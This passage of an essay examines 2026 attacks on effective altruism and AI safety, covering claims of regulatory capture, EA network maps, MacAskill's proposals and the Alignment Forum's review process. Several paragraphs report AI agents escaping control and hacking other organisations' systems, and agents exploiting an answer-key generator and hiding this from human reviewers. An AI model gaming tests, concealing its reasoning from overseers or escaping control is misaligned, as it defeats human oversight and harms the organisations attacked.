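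The campaign has not obviously worked. Forlini cites a *Politico* poll in which 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity, and reports that anti-AI feeling seemed to have grown since the attacks began. Coxon's resignation and Amodei's essay came in the same weeks, so it is hard to know whether the attacks made any difference.

### Exaggeration, capture and China

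The critics disagree about the danger. Trump calls the takeover story a hoax, while Sacks says the worries are legitimate but overblown. Sacks's biggest fear is that a company will train a superintelligence to regard itself as a new species, free to reject human instructions. He blames Anthropic's approach to training for this risk, but many safety researchers would recognise the fear.

Some of Trump's own staff are worried as well. Hindustan Times' *Inside the White House Tussle to Sway Trump on AI*, a *Wall Street Journal* report, says that the chief of staff, Susie Wiles, and the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, have met other officials almost daily to discuss AI risks. Bessent feared that AI-led cyberattacks could wreck the banking system. A senior official called Mythos, the Anthropic model released in the spring, a "red flashing light". The article doesn't suggest that any of these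 people are effective altruists. They became alarmed by looking at what the systems could do, which counts against the theory that a few donors manufactured the alarm. They don't necessarily expect human extinction, since AI could cause a banking collapse without taking over.

The capture argument depends on costs. Suppose that testing a model costs $10 million. That is 0.1% of revenue for a company that takes in $10 billion a year, and half the revenue of a start-up that takes in $20 million. A uniform rule would therefore help the large company even if both companies disliked it. Anthropic replies that the laws it has supported exempt smaller developers, which addresses the problem of cost but not of delay. Sacks expects models to wait in a queue for approval, and that delay may hurt a company trying to catch up more than the cost of testing would.

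However, one of Amodei's proposals seems poorly suited to regulatory capture. Anthropic now waits 14 days before letting any new model that advances the frontier help build its successors, except in safety work. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. If the law covered the same models, the leading company would have to wait most often, and its rivals could use the time to catch up.

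The same article quotes Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video start-up, who thinks the regulator is the weak point of the plan. He says Amodei worries at length about aligning AI but not at all about aligning the officials with a kill switch over it. That is a fair concern about any powerful agency, and it doesn't depend on anyone's ties to EA.

The critics can use Amodei's own figures on China. He says that American labs are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. In September, according to Business Today's *Don't kill the Golden Goose*, he hoped that slowing down might buy "an extra year or two" to work on alignment. If the United States alone slowed down by that much, it would lose its whole lead. Amodei knows this and wants coordination that includes authoritarian governments, but that plan depends on China agreeing and keeping its word. This seems to me the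 administration's most serious objection, and it does not depend on effective altruism.

It also assumes that the country that builds the most powerful AI will control it. OpenAI lost control of some of its agents in July. If a much more capable system escaped in the same way, it would not matter much which country had built it.

### What the attackers stand to gain

Trump questioned why chief executives would ask for regulation that could cripple their own companies. Sacks suggests the answer lies in who profits. The same question applies to Sacks, because ethics officials made his venture firm sell only some of its AI holdings when he joined the government. The firm still has stakes in many AI start-ups and in Musk's SpaceX, which also develops AI. According to the *Wall Street Journal* report, some administration officials privately looked into whether he could profit from blocking regulation.

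In May 2026 Sacks persuaded Trump, in a last-minute call, to scrap an executive order that would have given the government longer to review AI models. Trump later signed a weaker one. Mark Zuckerberg, Huang and Musk each spoke to Trump against the standards body that Hassabis wanted, partly because they feared it would concentrate power in OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They may be right, but they also have a stake in the industry, since Meta builds rival models and Nvidia sells the chips.

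Huang has given money towards Trump's new White House ballroom, and Meta has also pledged money. Donors on the other side of the argument are just as generous. OpenAI's Greg Brockman and his wife have given $25 million to Trump and organisations linked to him, while Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was backing Amodei's call to slow down.

A reader who discounts Amodei's warnings because of his Anthropic shares should therefore discount Sacks's claims similarly, though none of this shows that Sacks is wrong about the DMV.

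### Reading a map of ties

As Coxon's thread spread, Sacks and his co-hosts suggested that the outcry was a coordinated "psyop". The Stanford Review tried to show this in an article alleging a "premeditated" effort by effective altruists to win public support for a slowdown. The article goes through the summer's events in order and lists the EA connections of the people involved in each.

Its treatment of Page Hedley, one of the leaders of Guidelight, is typical.

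| Tie | What it shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| An EA Forum account since 2015 | A long-standing interest in EA | Whether he agrees with it; critics have accounts too |
| A talk at the EA Global conference in 2016 | The organisers wanted to hear from him | What he said, and what he thinks ten years later |
| A post as director at Longview Philanthropy, 2024–25 | He worked for a grantmaker in the network and knows people there | Whether Longview had any part in the letter |
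| $17.9 million from FTX's Future Fund to Longview | Longview took Bankman-Fried's money | Anything about Hedley, who arrived more than a year after FTX collapsed |
| An advisory role at the Forecasting Research Institute, which gets most of its money from Coefficient Giving | A current tie to a body that depends on the largest EA-linked funder | Whether the funder knew about the letter |

Together, the ties make it reasonable to say that Hedley has spent years in and around effective altruism. It is probably fair to call him an effective altruist, although the article doesn't quote him calling himself one. None of the ties shows that anyone told him what to do.

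The label fits his colleague Steven Adler much less well. The article connects Adler to EA through the Roots of Progress Institute and its founder, Jason Crawford, whom it calls a "fellow effective altruist". Crawford is better known for the progress movement, which advocates faster technological growth. The article also omits that Adler used to work on safety at OpenAI, a more obvious reason for him to care about an accident there. It wrongly says that the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn leads the Future of Life Institute. Tallinn helped found the institute, but its president is the physicist Max Tegmark.

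Even accurate ties are less surprising than they look. In a field of 2,000 people who each know 50 of the others at random, any two people have about a 70% chance of sharing at least one acquaintance. Real friendships cluster, so the true figure would differ, but an investigator willing to count employers, donors, former flatmates and former partners will connect almost anyone in a small field to almost anyone else.

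DataRepublican, a conservative blogger, mapped the whole EA network from a similar starting point. Her post announcing the map recalls that people on X followed the money behind the calls for a slowdown and kept finding effective altruism. But they had started with people who wanted a slowdown. To learn whether EA ties explain that opinion, they would also have to look at people who oppose a slowdown, some of whom have EA ties too. Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI a reported $30 million in 2017. Musk and Peter Thiel have both funded parts of the movement, and Musk helped stall the standards body.

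The post also argues that effective altruists need no evidence of danger, because any chance above zero, multiplied by extinction, justifies whatever they want to do. This is the problem of fanaticism again, and it is a fair criticism of some longtermist arithmetic, but not of Hubinger, who thinks the chance is above 10%. The post is stronger when it draws on the economist Friedrich Hayek, who distrusted anyone claiming to know enough about the future to plan other people's lives. But it makes the same kind of claim itself when it says that the catastrophes would-be planners warn about have never materialised "and never will".

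Guilt by association means rejecting a claim because of who else holds it or whom its author knows. The Stanford Review argues this way against METR and Redwood. Their report is about what OpenAI's agents did, and refuting it requires finding a mistake in it. The Review instead tells readers that Redwood's founder once dated an FTX executive who later went to prison. The White House memo argues in much the same way by putting Amodei in the same document as abortion and digital minds.

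Ties between evaluators and AI companies do matter when people have to take the evaluators' word. Amodei wants outside evaluators inside AI companies, and METR is an obvious candidate. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) objects that the evaluators would come from organizations that Anthropic, its investors or effective altruists control. "Control" is too strong, but a bank's auditor should not be an old flatmate of its chief executive, and AI evaluators should meet the same standard. Lawmakers could address much of this problem by having a public agency choose the evaluators and requiring them to disclose their ties.

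Funding a particular campaign is also a stronger tie than having an old forum account. According to the Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA*, the AI campaign Humans First grew out of a project that the Center for AI Safety had set up, with early funding from Open Philanthropy. Conservatives who come across the campaign might well want to know about these ties.

Evidence of coordination would be, for example, messages fixing the timing of announcements in advance, drafts shared between supposedly independent groups, or a grant for a particular campaign on a particular date. The Stanford Review comes closest to providing this in the case of Coxon. The *Wall Street Journal* published its interview with him 18 minutes before he posted his thread. His account was less than a week old and had no followers, yet three accounts reposted the thread within 15 minutes, including those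 of Encode AI's general counsel and the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo. Some people probably knew the thread was coming.

So Coxon appears to have planned his exit with a newspaper and perhaps with some allies, as whistleblowers often do. This falls far short of showing that effective altruists planned the summer's events. OpenAI ran the test that went wrong, and the letter's organisers acknowledged the help they had received. Coxon attacked both Anthropic and OpenAI by name, which he would be unlikely to do if he were trying to help Anthropic before its share sale. The article itself concedes that the recommendations might reduce existential risk.

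Members of the supposed network also disagree in public. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi, a prominent voice in AI safety, complains that Anthropic is racing to build superintelligence while claiming to set a good example, and calls the standards the company considers good "woefully inadequate".

### Singer's reply and The New Republic's

Peter Singer at first thought the Defense Department's slogan was satire. In his October column, he says the memo gives him too much credit as EA's philosophical authority and brings up his most controversial opinions without showing that they influenced the movement. He points to the people effective altruists have helped. GiveWell estimates that donations to the charities it recommends will save more than 340,000 lives. In a 2024 survey of about 1,850 effective altruists, 61% would have put the movement's resources into relieving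 present suffering and 35% into long-term causes, which then included AI safety.

This is a good answer to the claim that effective altruists don't care about living people, but a weaker one to Sacks, who complains about lobbying and money in AI. Singer also admits that concern about AI has grown a great deal since the survey. He says he has never been an AI doomer and has often criticised the attention some effective altruists give to extinction. But he wants governments to control AI, because he no longer considers an extremely serious accident a long-term problem. He fears that turning AI safety into a partisan weapon will make international cooperation impossible, as he thinks happened with climate change.

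A 12 October article in The New Republic, a left-wing magazine, criticises both sides in a fight between effective altruists and the "techno-fascist right", two groups that it says overlap. It argues that EA gives very rich people a moral excuse for getting richer, since they can promise to do good with the money later. It also accuses effective altruists of deferring to a chosen elite.

Its main example compares a $10,000 programme that helps former prisoners find work with spending the same money on malaria nets, which it says could save as many as eight lives. That figure counts only the price of the nets. At GiveWell's estimate of the full cost per life, the money would save two or three people. The magazine finds such comparisons distasteful, as many readers will, but the same $10,000 can't pay for both, so someone still has to choose.

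Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, makes a right-wing version of the complaint about elites. In a post that Yáñez-Richards quotes for the news agency EFE, he compares the obsession with AI safety to Marxism-Leninism. He says that the old vanguard claimed to know where history was going, that the new one claims to know the probabilities, and that both conclude a few enlightened people must restrict everyone else for their own good. Palantir sells software to the American military, whose leaders were arguing with Anthropic about such restrictions.

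### The same complaint, opposite policies

Some of these arguments resemble those of AI ethics researchers. Like Sacks, Bender and Hanna think that frightening talk about AI works as marketing. DAIR did not want a small group that depends on Silicon Valley's money to decide what counts as a risk, and Sacks says much the same about the people he calls doomers. They also overlap on the Hugging Face attack. Khlaaf blamed OpenAI for poor engineering, and Sacks said in September that it was up to the companies to "maintain control of their products".

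AI ethics researchers and Sacks disagree about the purpose of frightening talk about AI. The researchers think it helps companies avoid responsibility for harm they are already doing, so they want more laws. Sacks thinks it helps one company get laws that hurt its competitors, so he wants as few new laws as possible.

| Issue | Trump and Sacks | AI ethics researchers |
|---|---|---|
| New duties for AI companies | Existing liability and fraud laws are largely enough | Companies should disclose their training data and model design, and answer for what their products put out |
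| Who should decide | A strong president using the powers he already has | People affected by the systems, including migrants, artists and gig workers |
| Data centres | Build more of them, quickly | Gebru considers them harmful to the environment and not really necessary |
| State AI laws | Federal law should override them | Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute testified against a ban in May 2025 |

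The AI Now Institute and Anthropic both opposed the White House on state laws, although they distrust each other. Andreessen had already counted both camps as enemies in his manifesto.

Karpf and Noah share Sacks's suspicion of Amodei but draw the opposite conclusion, that the companies' self-interest is a reason for Congress to write stricter rules than Amodei has asked for. Karpf (2026), who studies politics and technology, agrees with Amodei in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but doesn't trust him to do anything about it. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf points out that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's share sale. Amodei compares METR's monitoring to bank supervision, but Karpf replies that bank supervisors are effective only because the government can impose serious penalties. In *There's a Right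 Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, Noah (2026) calls Trump a fool for rejecting regulation, but doesn't want Anthropic and OpenAI to design it.

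## The communities' own defence

Effective altruists and AI safety researchers don't usually deny that they have shaped the debate about AI. They argue that they earned their influence by working on a serious danger when universities and governments mostly ignored it. They also say that the danger threatens people alive today, that prominent scientists outside effective altruism have come to fear it too, and that no leader tells the movement what to think.

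### An early start on a neglected problem

Effective altruists prefer causes that few other people work on, because the tenth researcher in a field can take up a large question that nobody has studied, while the ten-thousandth mostly refines existing work. In the early 2010s, governments and big foundations were already spending billions of dollars on malaria, and only a few small institutes studied catastrophic risk from AI. Someone who thought both problems were serious therefore had a good reason to choose AI.

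Singer (2026), in *The critics of the effective altruism movement don’t understand it*, praises the people who committed to AI safety before ChatGPT's release. Nadav Brandes, a genetics researcher at October's EA conference in New York, told AFP (carried by Khaleej Times) that he at first found the movement's interest in AI "a little bit off-putting", but that nobody would take the issue very seriously today without those pioneers.

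Brandes is probably exaggerating. As Singer notes in his newspaper column, Alan Turing warned in the 1950s that machines might get out of control, so the idea is much older than EA. The communities added salaries, institutes and people who worked on the problem full time. Without them, ChatGPT would surely still have alarmed some scientists, but those scientists would have had less research to turn to.

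The argument also holds only for a time. MacAskill (2025), in *Effective altruism in the age of AGI*, estimates that a newcomer to technical safety research can now start on about $1 million a year at some employers, including shares. A field with such salaries is no longer neglected in the way it was in 2012. These communities became influential because they arrived early, but that doesn't entitle them to remain so. Their early arrival also helps explain the critics' complaint, because the first people in a field choose its questions with nobody there to object.

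### The danger to people alive now

Although MacAskill helped to invent longtermism, he writes that it is "not all that cruxy" for work on AI, meaning that the case for this work depends little on it. He expects change so rapid that ordinary concern for future generations is enough to justify the work. Claire Zabel, then a grantmaker at Open Philanthropy, made a similar argument in June 2022, five months before FTX collapsed, so effective altruists did not invent it to escape that scandal.

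The argument requires only a probability and the number of people alive today. Evan Hubinger's estimate is more than 10% within ten years. If the figure is exactly 10% and eight billion people are alive, the expected toll is 800 million deaths, or 80 million a year, compared with the 60 million or so people who now die each year from all causes. Each person's risk is roughly 1% a year, about 90 times an average American's risk of dying on the road. Governments already require seat belts, crash tests and driving licences to reduce road deaths.

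Delaying AI as a precaution may also delay cures. If AI would have prevented every death, a one-year pause would lead to the deaths of 0.75% of everyone alive, so it would have to lower the chance of extinction by more than 0.75 percentage points to save lives on balance. If AI would have prevented only one death in ten, the threshold would be 0.075 points.

| Chance of extinction | Expected deaths among people alive now | Share of the risk a one-year pause must remove, if AI would have prevented every death | The same, if AI would have prevented one death in ten |
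|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 800 million | 7.5% | 0.75% |
| 1% | 80 million | 75% | 7.5% |
| 0.1% | 8 million | More than all of it | 75% |

If Hubinger's estimate of the risk is right, a year's pause looks sensible even on absurdly optimistic assumptions about medicine, provided that researchers use the year to remove about a thirteenth of the risk. If the risk is 0.1%, a pause is very hard to justify for the sake of people alive today. The case for precaution can therefore be made without counting future generations, but it then depends almost entirely on the forecast of risk.

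The objection that concern about AI comes from counting imaginary people does not apply to someone who puts the chance of extinction at 10% and counts only the living. DataRepublican's *I mapped 25+ GB of Effective Altruism material. Here's what I learned* presents spending a billion dollars on preventing a future AI catastrophe, rather than on malaria, as a result of giving weight to future lives. *Effective altruism is this century’s biggest idea*, a leader from The Economist reprinted in Hindustan Times, complains that in crude moral arithmetic even a small chance of extinction outweighs the needs of the living.

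The calculation doesn't show that 10% is right. Hubinger offered that figure as a personal opinion, and nobody can check it against past extinctions. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* (November 2026) objects to figures that look precise and empirical when they are neither. Its two writers, who say they have no special knowledge of AI, would rather examine how software could actually cause a disaster. That is good advice, since moving between rows of the table changes the answer completely. But a government can't avoid the bet by refusing to name a number, because if it does nothing, it is acting as if the chance were low.

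The calculation also doesn't show who should make these decisions or whether a given safety project would work, and it weakens the communities' case for prioritising extinction over disasters that humanity would survive. On the cautious longtermist estimate of 10^14 future lives, extinction is about 100,000 times as bad as a disaster that kills a billion people but from which humanity recovers. If only people alive now count, it is eight times as bad. Someone who drops longtermism should therefore give much higher priority to wars and engineered pandemics that would spare most of humanity.

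Defenders who answer critics by counting only people alive today should take more interest in critics like Franzen (2026), who in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* is less afraid of AI wiping out humanity than of some people using it "to oppress, hurt and kill their fellow humans". Preventing extinction might still be the top priority if its probability really is 10%. But these defenders can't also rank problems as though trillions of future people were at stake.

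### Scientists from outside the movement

Geoffrey Hinton came to AI through decades of work on neural networks, the technology behind today's AI, not through effective altruism. He left Google in 2023 to speak freely about AI's dangers. One of his reasons for concern came from his own field: many copies of a digital model can share what each of them learns, which human brains can't do. Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of neural networks, praised Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, as Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) note in an anniversary post of the same name.

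Support from people such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio makes it hard to dismiss the fear as the belief of a sect, but it doesn't settle how large the risk is. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Hinton and Bengio, has long dismissed the idea that AI will wipe us out.

Hubinger is less clearly an outsider. MacAskill quotes the effective altruist Caleb Parikh's list of well-known AI researchers who are at least "EA-adjacent", and Hubinger is on it. So the 10% estimate comes from someone who knows Anthropic's systems well but also belongs to the circles whose judgement the critics distrust.

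### A movement without a leader

Sjir Hoeijmakers, head of Giving What We Can, told AFP it was good that EA has no leader or spokesperson, even if "sometimes the story doesn't get told". Shanil Wijesinghe, who works at a Canadian nonprofit, said that the movement is based on shared values that people can interpret differently.

AI safety researchers disagree with each other. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), which draws on 17 interviews with experts, found that many held the traditional view that the main threat is a takeover by misaligned AI. But the interviewer found more opposition to such views than expected, and the field seemed more divided than an outsider might guess.

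They also argue with each other in public. Clara Collier reviewed Yudkowsky and Soares's book unfavourably in *Asterisk*, and a fellow rationalist wrote a reply. *Contra Collier on IABIED* called her review disappointing but welcomed other critics' disputes over "everything from scaling laws to neuron speeds".

This is a good reply to anyone who imagines a single plan, but a weaker one to critics of the network, because people can disagree about the speed of neurons and still apply to the same funder. Without a leader, the movement also has nobody who can answer for it as a whole. Zachary Robinson runs the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), which can change its own conferences and forum but can't tell a billionaire what to fund.

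Robinson told AFP that AI safety currently gets the most emphasis, but that global health and development has for many years received much more money. Two weeks later, Jacobin's *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (2026) claimed that the money increasingly goes to other effective altruists. Both claims could be true, because Robinson sorts grants by cause and Jacobin sorts them by recipient. For example, a grant to a malaria charity run by effective altruists would support both.

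### What they did under scrutiny

Robinson sees the attacks of autumn 2026 as a chance for EA to open up. He told AFP that its ideas are "just strange enough" for people to misunderstand them in good faith, and that the movement can explain itself better. Better explanations may help with people who have only heard about EA's work on shrimp welfare, but they don't address critics who understand the ideas and object to how the movement handles money and power.

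Some events that autumn made his job harder. Jacobin reports that Manifund, an EA fundraising body, hired Caroline Ellison despite "considerable uproar". Ellison ran Bankman-Fried's trading firm and went to prison for her part in the fraud. People who have served their sentences need jobs, and hers is on the administrative staff. Still, the timing was very bad for a movement trying to show that it had learned from FTX.

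CEA has also reduced the staff time it gives the EA Forum, where effective altruists publish much of their self-criticism. In *moving on from the ea forum*, a member of CEA's online team estimates that the site has a little over 1.5 full-time staff in 2026 and may get less. The team member also expects that from 2027 CEA will do more to work out how to do the most good, as well as promoting the idea. That might please hbesceli (2026), who thinks, in *My disagreements with CEA’s approach to stewarding EA*, that CEA concentrates too much on growth, and who worries that the movement has become more ideological and less interested in the truth.

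### MacAskill's proposal

William MacAskill had proposed a larger change in October 2025, almost a year before the Defense Department's slogan. He saw two common attitudes among effective altruists. Some thought AI safety had outgrown EA, which could now fade away, while others wanted to return to poverty and animal welfare. He wants the movement to take on the whole transition to a society with AGI.

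He keeps global health, factory farming, pandemics and AI safety on his list of causes. He adds, among others, AI-assisted coups, the preservation of democracy, AI-driven persuasion, the character that companies give their models, the welfare of digital minds, and the governance of space. He suggests that the newer causes should make up 30% or more of what EA courses teach, and that AGI's effects on society should make up about half of the movement's online debate. He would have about 15% of members work outside the classic causes for now, rising to 30% or more.

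One of his arguments concerns students. A typical member of a university group is about 20 and, he assumes, needs three years to become useful in AI safety, so would start contributing in 2028. If AI takes over before then, the student is too late to help. If it arrives later, he thinks a takeover is less likely and the other problems matter more. He admits there is a strong counterargument that AI safety groups are booming and a campus that starts an EA group instead would miss out on that growth.

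MacAskill thinks improving the movement's judgement now matters more than recruiting, because he expects hundreds of people newly rich from AI to give away billions. He borrows a formula from economics in which the good a movement does equals its money and labour multiplied by the quality of its ideas and institutions. Roughly speaking, if better judgement makes each dollar do 10% more good, it is worth $100 million to a movement that spends $1 billion and $1 billion to one that spends $10 billion.

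A commenter replied that the movement does plenty of good without new ideas, noting that GiveWell had just raised a record $310 million in a year from donors other than Open Philanthropy. The commenter also argued that people who have spent years learning one field should not rush to switch to another. MacAskill answered that social movements tend to get stuck on old priorities, citing environmentalists' opposition to nuclear power.

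MacAskill's proposal would bring EA somewhat closer to AI ethics. DAIR complained in its 2023 statement about the concentration of power, and MacAskill wants more people working on that. But false arrests and badly paid data workers don't appear on his list, and his inclusion of space and digital minds will confirm the worst suspicions of anyone who accepts the TESCREAL critique. He also imagines effective altruists contributing to a "second Enlightenment" by helping to decide what institutions the age of AGI should have. That will sound like an admission to critics who ask who gave this group the right to decide. The Economist fears in a leader that many effective altruists in Silicon Valley think only they can be trusted with AI.

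MacAskill also criticises what he calls the "PR mentality" that EA adopted after FTX. He has the impression that its communications staff want to play down the focus on AI, and he thinks they are wrong to. Singer, by contrast, says in AP's *Peter Singer, a champion of effective altruism, brings his giving movement*, a December 2026 interview, that it is "a complete mischaracterization" to describe EA as all about AI safety. In his view, AI safety isn't even the majority element. He is right that many members care most about poverty. But MacAskill, the movement's most prominent living founder, wants AGI to fill half its online debate, so outsiders who associate EA with AI have not simply misunderstood it.

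### People who drop the label

Many people who work on AI safety no longer call themselves effective altruists, if they ever did. MacAskill meets them at Constellation, a shared office for safety researchers in Berkeley. He says they think EA helped them see the importance of AI about ten years early, and that they can now get on with the work. On university campuses, AI safety groups are often displacing EA groups.

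Arguing for AI safety without appealing to effective altruism (EA) or longtermism can be honest. Someone who fears that AI will kill them within ten years doesn't need a view on global health or the distant future. But some of the shift towards this argument was deliberate. Zabel's 2022 post advised effective altruists who recruit people to work on existential risk to emphasise the risk more and EA and longtermism less. A student who joins an AI safety group on those terms hears an argument that doesn't need the philosophy, which is fair, but may never learn which donor funds the group.

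These denials have not satisfied critics. Torres still counts Dario Amodei among the very first effective altruists, and Scribner cites *Time*'s finding that Anthropic's early staff and funders had deep ties to EA. Singer's defence makes the denials look even weaker, because he credits effective altruists with inspiring the leaders of AI companies to call for a slower pace. If that is true, the movement influenced Amodei whether or not he belongs to it. Defenders who credit the movement for his essay therefore can't treat his denial as settling the question.

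Besides Hubinger, Parikh's list includes Beth Barnes, who founded METR, and Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research. Both groups investigated the Hugging Face attack. A reporter who asked whether they were effective altruists might get a hesitant answer that told readers very little. Asking who funds their organisations and where they worked before would be more useful.

When effective altruists drop the label, ordinary readers find the movement's influence harder to trace, though an investigator with a database of grants is barely hindered. Routine disclosure of funders and past employers would help both, without requiring anyone to declare their philosophy. MacAskill would go further. He thinks the movement has swung too far towards hiding the affiliation, and wants experienced effective altruists to "own their EA affiliation" in public.

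### Were they right all along?

Singer says the movement "has been right for some time about AI". Its members warned a decade ago that AI would not necessarily do what we want, and in 2026 agents made by OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' systems. The Economist credits effective altruists with repeatedly predicting AI's rapid progress, and says many of the year's incidents resemble scary scenarios they described on their blogs years ago.

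Some people outside the movement have changed their minds as well. The columnist in DT Next's *Loss of control* met Nate Soares in May and decided that writing about extinction would be premature at best, but he wrote the column after the incidents. *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, published in The Nation, a left-wing magazine with no stake in EA, urges readers to be afraid and calls for aggressive regulation.

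The communities deserve some credit because safety researchers had worried for years that capable AI would learn to deceive the people checking it, when many others dismissed the idea as science fiction. According to Hindustan Times' *The road to rogue AI, and the technical shortcut behind it*, OpenAI's agents figured out how the system that generated the answer keys to their tasks worked. They then spent days building a way to hide this because they were concerned that a human might read their transcripts and disqualify them.

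A prediction deserves more credit the more outcomes it rules out. The prediction that "AI will not necessarily do as we wish" is consistent with nearly any failure, and Turing could have made it. A fair test would collect the communities' dated forecasts and count both the hits and the misses. It would probably flatter the communities less than a search for blog posts whose predictions came true. When a forum user checked the story that LessWrong had foreseen Covid-19, the record was less flattering than the story.

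Singer also defines "misaligned" AI as AI that tends to want to destroy humanity. Researchers normally use the word for AI that pursues goals its makers didn't intend. The incidents showed misalignment only in the usual sense. OpenAI didn't want its agents to attack Hugging Face, but the agents were trying to do well in a test rather than destroy humanity.

The more the incidents would surprise someone who expects AI to remain manageable, the more they should raise an estimate of the risk of extinction. Suppose you thought there was a 5% chance that AI would eventually kill everyone, and that incidents like these were 90% likely in a world where it does. If you thought they were 45% likely in a world where people keep AI under control, your estimate should rise to about 9.5%. If you thought they were only 9% likely in that safer world, it should rise to about 34%.

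Cybersecurity practitioners mostly weren't surprised. According to *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents*, a September 2026 essay by critics of the extinction argument, they blamed companies that had neglected basic precautions. Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026) criticizes the word "rogue" because it makes software sound like a person and hides other problems. Breakthrough Journal finds little evidence that the agents acted of their own volition, but adds that software can do terrible damage without volition.

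Ajeya Cotra, who helped to investigate the attack, interprets the same events very differently. The Nation quotes her as feeling that the incident was "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover", though it is unclear how one would measure that. More usefully, she argues that later swarms may hide their activity better, so the absence of further scandals would not prove that companies had fixed the problem.

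The Normal Technology essay tries to combine these readings. It argues that known methods of controlling AI agents would have prevented the Hugging Face attack, but that controlling more capable agents is still an unsolved problem. It says better alignment would not be enough to prevent such incidents, and recommends legal liability for AI companies, research on control, and rules about how companies organise themselves.

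If that is correct, the communities saw part of the danger but put too much faith in one remedy. They can partly answer this, because Shlegeris's group did much to establish AI control as a field, and MacAskill cites control as important work that effective altruists noticed before most people did. Anthropic's case is harder for them to answer, because it is the leading AI company with the closest ties to their network and it had the same kind of failure as OpenAI. The Nation counts four companies that its agents hacked.

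## How the Alignment Forum and its community produce research

Safety researchers published many of their early arguments about deceptive AI as posts on LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, without the review a journal would require. Critics think outsiders have little reason to trust research that a small community writes and judges itself. Members answer that anyone can read and criticize what they publish, and that academic review is slow and often bad.

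### How a post reaches the Forum

A non-member can get a post onto the Forum in two ways. They can publish it on LessWrong, where other users vote and comment on it, and hope that a Forum member promotes it, or they can submit it to the Forum directly. The AI Alignment Forum's *Note! This is how submissions work for non-members* promises a decision within three days and at least one sentence of explanation if the post is rejected. The post is public on LessWrong during the review and stays there whatever the decision.

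Members of the AI Alignment Forum can post without waiting in the queue. They can also promote other people's work, so the team that runs the site regards them more as curators than as authors. According to the Forum's *Welcome & FAQ!*, this power requires "significant trust", and a professional job in alignment doesn't guarantee membership. Usually several existing members must be excited about a person's work before that person becomes a member. The Forum also counts votes separately from LessWrong, so a post popular with LessWrong readers can have a low score on the Forum.

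Explaining the Forum to outsiders doesn't seem to have been a priority. These rules date from August 2021, and the site still displayed them in November 2026. The site's membership estimate is just as old, so it's a poor guide to how active the Forum is now. The section headed *How do I get started in AI Alignment research?* lists four series of posts and nothing on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. Readers pointed out this gap years ago, and someone from the team agreed to fix it.

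In 2021, before the rules changed, an outside researcher complained of "a long and opaque process" in *The Alignment Forum should have more transparent membership standards*. The researcher, who had summarised 70 papers on interpretability with a co-author, had applied for membership three times and could reach the team only through a personal contact. The summaries were on the Forum, but a software bug prevented the researcher from answering comments there.

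A member of the team apologised in the comments and explained that the Forum doesn't answer applications, because it invites people when it chooses to. Before the launch, almost every researcher the team consulted had said they wouldn't take part in a forum open to everyone. The team member added that most academic discussion is closed too, and that few fields let the public read so much of it.

The researcher replied in *The Alignment Forum should have more transparent membership standards* that anyone can at least submit a paper to a conference, and that getting a safety paper into one had been easier than getting the post onto the Forum. The two were using "closed" in different senses, since the Forum is open to readers but fairly closed to new members. Readers can check a claim without being members, but membership affects whose work gets attention.

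The 2021 rules dealt with the silence but did little to change how people become members. In *How does one get invited to the alignment forum*, someone who had approved three or four applicants listed the usual routes: writing comments that members promote, doing good alignment work under a name the approver recognises, or coming to the right event. A researcher in Nairobi can do the first from home, but the other two favour people who already know the community.

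### What the filter checks

When members promote a post, they recommend it to other researchers. Nobody has to rerun the experiment or check the proof first, and any criticism comes afterwards in the comments. The FAQ calls the site's voting a form of "peer review", but this uses the term loosely, because a vote takes a second and may only mean that someone enjoyed the post.

| | Alignment Forum | Machine-learning conference |
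|---|---|---|
| Who can submit | Anyone | Anyone |
| Who decides | Members and site administrators | Usually three or four anonymous reviewers and a senior researcher |
| Time to a decision | Up to three days for direct submissions | About three months at the fastest |
| What the author receives | At least one sentence if rejected, plus any public comments | Written reviews |
| What happens to rejected work | It stays public on LessWrong | The author can post it online or submit it elsewhere |

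The founders of a planned Alignment journal call the feedback on forums and preprints "extremely uneven" and say that all but the most popular work often lacks deep expert review.

That unevenness greatly affects how well open comment catches mistakes. Suppose a casual reader has a 5% chance of noticing a mistake in a paper and an assigned reviewer has a 30% chance. Three reviewers will catch it about two times in three. Sixty casual readers will catch it 95% of the time, but three will do so only 14% of the time. The 5% and 30% are invented, but with any similar figures, open comment is more likely than peer review to catch a mistake in a famous post and much less likely to catch one in an obscure post.

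### Why researchers skip peer review

The journalist Celia Ford investigated these habits in Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* (2025). Transformer discloses in the article that its main funder is Coefficient Giving, the largest EA-linked funder of AI safety. Ford is still quite critical of the people around that funder, which makes her criticism more credible.

She quotes a 2023 LessWrong post by David Krueger, now a professor at the University of Montreal, about why safety researchers outside universities don't publish in academic venues. They told him that they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, that they didn't know how to write machine-learning papers, and that they were too busy and nobody wanted to. The first reason is the most worrying, because researchers who talk only to colleagues can't know which outsider would have found a mistake they missed.

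Other researchers told Transformer that they had no time to wait. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, said that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which at the frontier of AI is like three years elsewhere. For someone who expects AGI in two years, three months is an eighth of the time left. This is a reason to publish online first, but the author can still submit the paper to a conference on the same day.

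Researchers throughout machine learning, not just those in the safety community, put papers on preprint sites such as arXiv before review. By the time a conference opens, most people have already seen its big papers on Twitter. The safety community is more unusual in how often its work never goes on to be reviewed.

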